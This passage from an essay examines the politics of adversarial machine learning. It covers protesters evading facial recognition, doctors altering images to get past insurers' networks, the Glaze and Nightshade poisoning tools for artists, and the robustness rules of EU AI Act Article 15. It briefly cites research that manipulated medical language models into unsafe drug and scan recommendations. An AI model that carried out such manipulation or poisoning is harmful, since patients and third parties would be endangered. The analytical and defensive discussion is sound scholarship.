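Offert and Bell show how a harmless category can also go wrong. They used feature visualisation to look for oddities in ImageNet's categories. The method can mislead. In the picture for "sunglasses", they took the landscapes reflected in the lenses for deserts, but they had imagined the desert. They therefore checked what they saw against the training photographs. The picture for "fence" seemed to contain people, and some of the roughly 1,300 training photographs did show people confined behind fences.

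A person behind a fence makes such a network more likely to classify a picture as a fence. When Offert and Bell put one of these photographs into Google's reverse image search, it returned the Wikipedia article on chain-link fencing, although the person was much more prominent than the fence. They think Google's system probably has some connection with ImageNet but could not confirm it. This would not count as a failure on any test of accuracy or robustness, because the photograph's official label is "fence".

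## Who gets called an adversary?

Whoever decides which labels are correct usually also decides who counts as an attacker. People who write threat models assume that the system's owner has defined the right output, so they treat anyone who makes the system produce a different one as the attacker, whether the owner is a hospital or a secret police force. When Wiener modelled a bomber pilot as the opponent, nobody on his side had reason to ask whether the pilot might be in the right, but people do ask this about someone who hides from a camera.

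### Protesters and cameras

In 2019 the US military research agency DARPA announced a programme to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert, Penney and colleagues objected in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that DARPA never said whom the systems should be safe from. They pointed out that an attacker could be a criminal, but could equally be a pro-democracy protester or an academic checking whether the training data were inclusive.

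Their main example is facial recognition, which police, employers and landlords use on people who often have no say in it. Clearview AI collected pictures of faces from the internet, and people who wanted to opt out of its database had to send it an image of their government ID. A recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that makes it better at recognising masked faces works against both.

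Albert and colleagues give other examples of useful attacks. Photographers could alter their pictures of a protest so that software does not detect the faces. Someone could probe a facial recognition system to find out whether its makers trained it on her picture, which might help her take them to court. People could extract information from a lender's model to learn whether race or gender affects its decisions. A lender that secures its model against theft also makes this harder to find out.

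The paper also describes a hypothetical arms race. Protesters wear masks, and the state buys software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with adversarial patterns and, once the software can handle that, to printed glasses like those of Sharif and colleagues. The state then abandons face recognition and identifies people by their irises or gait. The researchers admit that this may seem far-fetched. The scenario is also weak evidence that defences lead to more invasive surveillance, because a state that could not recognise masked faces might have turned to gait recognition sooner.

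Albert and colleagues draw their remedies from efforts to restrain the spyware trade. Companies would turn away customers with poor human rights records and refuse to help a government harden its systems against protesters. Products would record how people use and attack them, and shut down when they detect misuse. But a record of attacks on a police system would also be a record of people who tried to avoid it, so its effect would depend largely on who could read it. Albert and colleagues concede that voluntary measures have had limited success against systematic abuse of spyware.

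### Fraud or workaround?

In medicine, the person who alters an input may be a doctor, and the system may belong to an insurer. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect eye damage from diabetes, collapsed lungs and melanoma. The networks' accuracy on unaltered images was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%, respectively. A repeated gradient attack with a bound of 0.02 reduced all three to zero. Attacks developed against separately trained networks of the same design still reduced them to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%.

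The researchers thought money would give people a motive to fool a medical network. Many American dermatologists earn a fee for each procedure, and one in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary ones. To prevent this, an insurer might pay for removing a mole only if a network confirms from a photograph that surgery is necessary. A dishonest doctor could then alter the photograph to get the surgery approved.

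Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) published this warning in *Science* as *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. They knew of no sophisticated attacks of this kind in health care, but noted that doctors already choose billing codes to get claims past insurers' software. Some of this is plainly fraud, and some is hard to classify. For patients with obesity, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim, but to bill for the diseases that make it up, such as high blood pressure. A doctor who follows this advice enters only true codes but leaves out another true one. Finlayson and colleagues also imagine a doctor who is certain that her patient desperately needs an opioid painkiller and adds phrases to the record that she knows will get the prescription past a risk-scoring program.

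Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that such changes may be workarounds, meaning inputs that someone designs to make a model correct a mistake. If y is the true label, the two cases are

adversarial example: f(x) = y, but f(x + d) ≠ y
workaround: f(x) ≠ y, but f(x + d) = y.

The doctor may make the same change to the same image in both cases. Only y differs, and for a borderline mole, doctors may not know y or may disagree about it. Slee cites research by the legal scholar Jennifer Raso on welfare offices in Ontario, where an automated system had taken over decisions about benefits. Caseworkers learned to enter clients' data in ways that produced decisions closer to their own reading of the clients' needs and the law.

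The dispute affects what hospitals should do. Finlayson and colleagues suggested computing a digital fingerprint of each image when it was taken, so that investigators could later check whether anyone had changed it. Slee objected that this would stop workarounds as well as fraud, and reduce doctors to supervised data-entry technicians.

The check detects only that a photograph has been altered, so how much harm it would do depends on the doctors who alter photographs. Suppose an insurer's network labels 1,000 moles benign, and 30 of them are malignant. A careful doctor suspects 40 of the 1,000, 25 of which are malignant, and alters their photographs so that the network answers "malignant". If the check stops her, it spares 15 patients an unnecessary operation but denies 25 patients one they need. A dishonest doctor alters 200 of the photographs at random, and about six of them show malignant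 moles. Stopping him prevents about 194 unnecessary operations and six necessary ones.

Slee's objection goes too far in one respect, because a fingerprint shows only changes made after the picture was taken. Finlayson and colleagues point out that rotating an image can be enough to fool a network, and that a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. She can also write "lumbago" instead of "back pain", and a fingerprint check would not prevent either choice.

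Slee also argues that treating doctors as the most likely attackers adopts the insurer's point of view. This is a fair criticism of the *Science* article, which says little about attacks by insurers. But the 2018 paper described an insurer that alters images of mild eye disease to avoid paying for surgery, and suggested that a third party could process the original images. A fingerprint kept by the insurer would mainly expose tampering by doctors, whereas an independent party's copy could expose tampering by either side.

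A later biopsy can usually show whether a mole was malignant, and so whether the doctor corrected an error, although she may still have deceived the insurer. No such test can settle whether her opioid prescription evaded a safeguard, as the insurer's rule implies, or corrected a bad decision, as she judged. Calling her an attacker means siding with the insurer before anyone has examined the patient. Still, a workaround can leave misleading information in the record for the next doctor who relies on it. A quick and fair appeal would be better for everyone, but Slee cites a suggestion that some insurers routinely refuse covered treatments because they know doctors lack the time to appeal.

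### Artists who alter their own work

People can train an existing image generator to imitate an artist's style using a few of her pictures. Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from the University of Chicago, are meant to make this harder. An artist runs them on her pictures before publishing, and they make changes that are hard to see. Glaze is supposed to keep a model from learning her style. Nightshade is meant to damage models trained on pictures without permission by making them associate the contents of pictures with unrelated things. According to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded the two tools almost nine million times.

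The idea came partly from resistance to surveillance. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* recounts how an artist named Van Deun came across Fawkes, a tool from the same laboratory that alters photographs of people to protect them from facial recognition. She wrote to ask its makers whether it could also protect her art.

Here the person who adds the perturbation is the one seeking protection. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calls her "the artist" and the person who copies her style "the forger". A company that trains on pictures from the internet could describe the artist's perturbation as an attack on its data.

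The protection has not held up well. Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of five historical and five living artists. They asked online workers to compare imitations based on protected pictures with those based on unprotected ones, and concluded that even a forger with little skill could get around all three tools. They used online workers because most of the artists they approached did not want to take part in a study that would show the tools' weaknesses. The team told the tools' makers before publishing, and Glaze's makers released a version that protects against the methods in the study.

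In 2025, researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, which recognised Nightshade-treated pictures with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the protection. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security '25* (2025) says that such tools offer "only a false sense of protection". The team described its work as a call for better tools, though an artist who depends on the existing ones might reasonably see it as an attack.

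Glaze has some effect against people who are not trying to defeat it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites evidence that it still works to some extent after compression and moderate resizing, which happen to many pictures online. But *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026) found that protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs with different random starting points, so a good average can hide works that are hardly protected. The researchers built a predictor that can warn artists about such works, but they leave open which tools can withstand strong attempts at removal.

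Hönig and colleagues think the weakness is inherent because the artist has to act first. She cannot change a picture's protection once someone has downloaded it, while the forger can try one method after another or wait for a better one. Although she uses an attacker's technique, she is in a defender's position, because someone who attacks a classifier usually acts second, after the network is finished.

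### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act requires protection against some of these attacks for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in law enforcement, employment and health care. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. Providers must choose solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article also lists data poisoning, the manipulation of training data. Nightshade would fit that description, but an image generator is not usually a high-risk system.

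None of this applies yet. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The official text, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, leaves the wording of Article 15 as it was but sets new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
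| Uses listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement and employment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already on the market by then | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Most other systems already on the market by then | Only if their design changes significantly |

Article 15 does not apply directly to products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which cover cars and now machinery. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it can limit the requirements for Section A products because other laws protect people at least as well. A system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

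The article sets no minimum robust accuracy. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin argue in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that general rules without numbers must take account of theorems on unavoidable vulnerability. Those theorems rest on assumptions that photographs may not meet, but in practice no known training method makes a large image classifier fully resistant. Compliance will therefore depend largely on what level regulators accept as "appropriate". In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. also find shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards that will fill in the details.

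Article 15 puts duties on the makers of systems and does not itself forbid anyone to evade a system. But it makes no exception for good motives, so a police system that falls under it must resist a protester's patterned clothing as well as a fugitive's. Other parts of the Act, such as its list of prohibited practices, cover whether the police should have the system at all. The doctor's position is less clear. If she is an authorised user, she may not be an "unauthorised third party", and if her change corrects an error, she did not design it to cause a mistake, though the article has no rule on who decides what a mistake is.

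### Why security researchers keep the word

Security researchers can reply that most attacks on medical, traffic or financial systems would harm people other than the owner. A sticker that makes a car misread a speed limit endangers the passengers and others on the road. The Florida dermatologist's patients had operations they did not need, and insurance fraud raises costs for people who had no part in it. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes how researchers manipulated language models into recommending ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The paper lists drug companies and health care providers among those who might use such attacks to advance their own interests.

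Nobody appears to have counted how many real attacks harm third parties and how many help people resist a system. The claim about "most attacks" therefore rests largely on scenarios and laboratory tests, as does the case for protesters in printed glasses. But the scenarios in which third parties are harmed are serious enough to justify work on defences even without a count.

In this field, "attacker" is meant to describe a person's position, not their character. Engineers can then test whether a scan could be altered unnoticed before they agree on who might do it or why, and a method that works for one hospital can protect others. Albert and colleagues accept part of this, since they say that motives make no difference to the system. They also have ties to security research. One of them, Bruce Schneier, is a well-known security expert, and another, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, worked at Microsoft.

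People outside the field hear the word "adversary" as an accusation. According to Slee, some researchers define an attack as any attempt by a person to influence what a system decides about them, which would include writing an appealing CV. A definition that broad does not help anyone decide which attacks to prevent.

Engineers could keep a threat model technically neutral and still state in it who would be harmed if an attack succeeded and who would be harmed if a defence stopped it. A successful attack on the speed-limit sign would endanger everyone on the road, while stopping it would harm practically no one. But if a peaceful protester uses the attack to hide from a government that jails its critics, the defence would harm the protester, and practically no one would be harmed if the attack succeeded. Engineers could add this information without changing any formulas, but they would have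 to ask who is going to use the defence.
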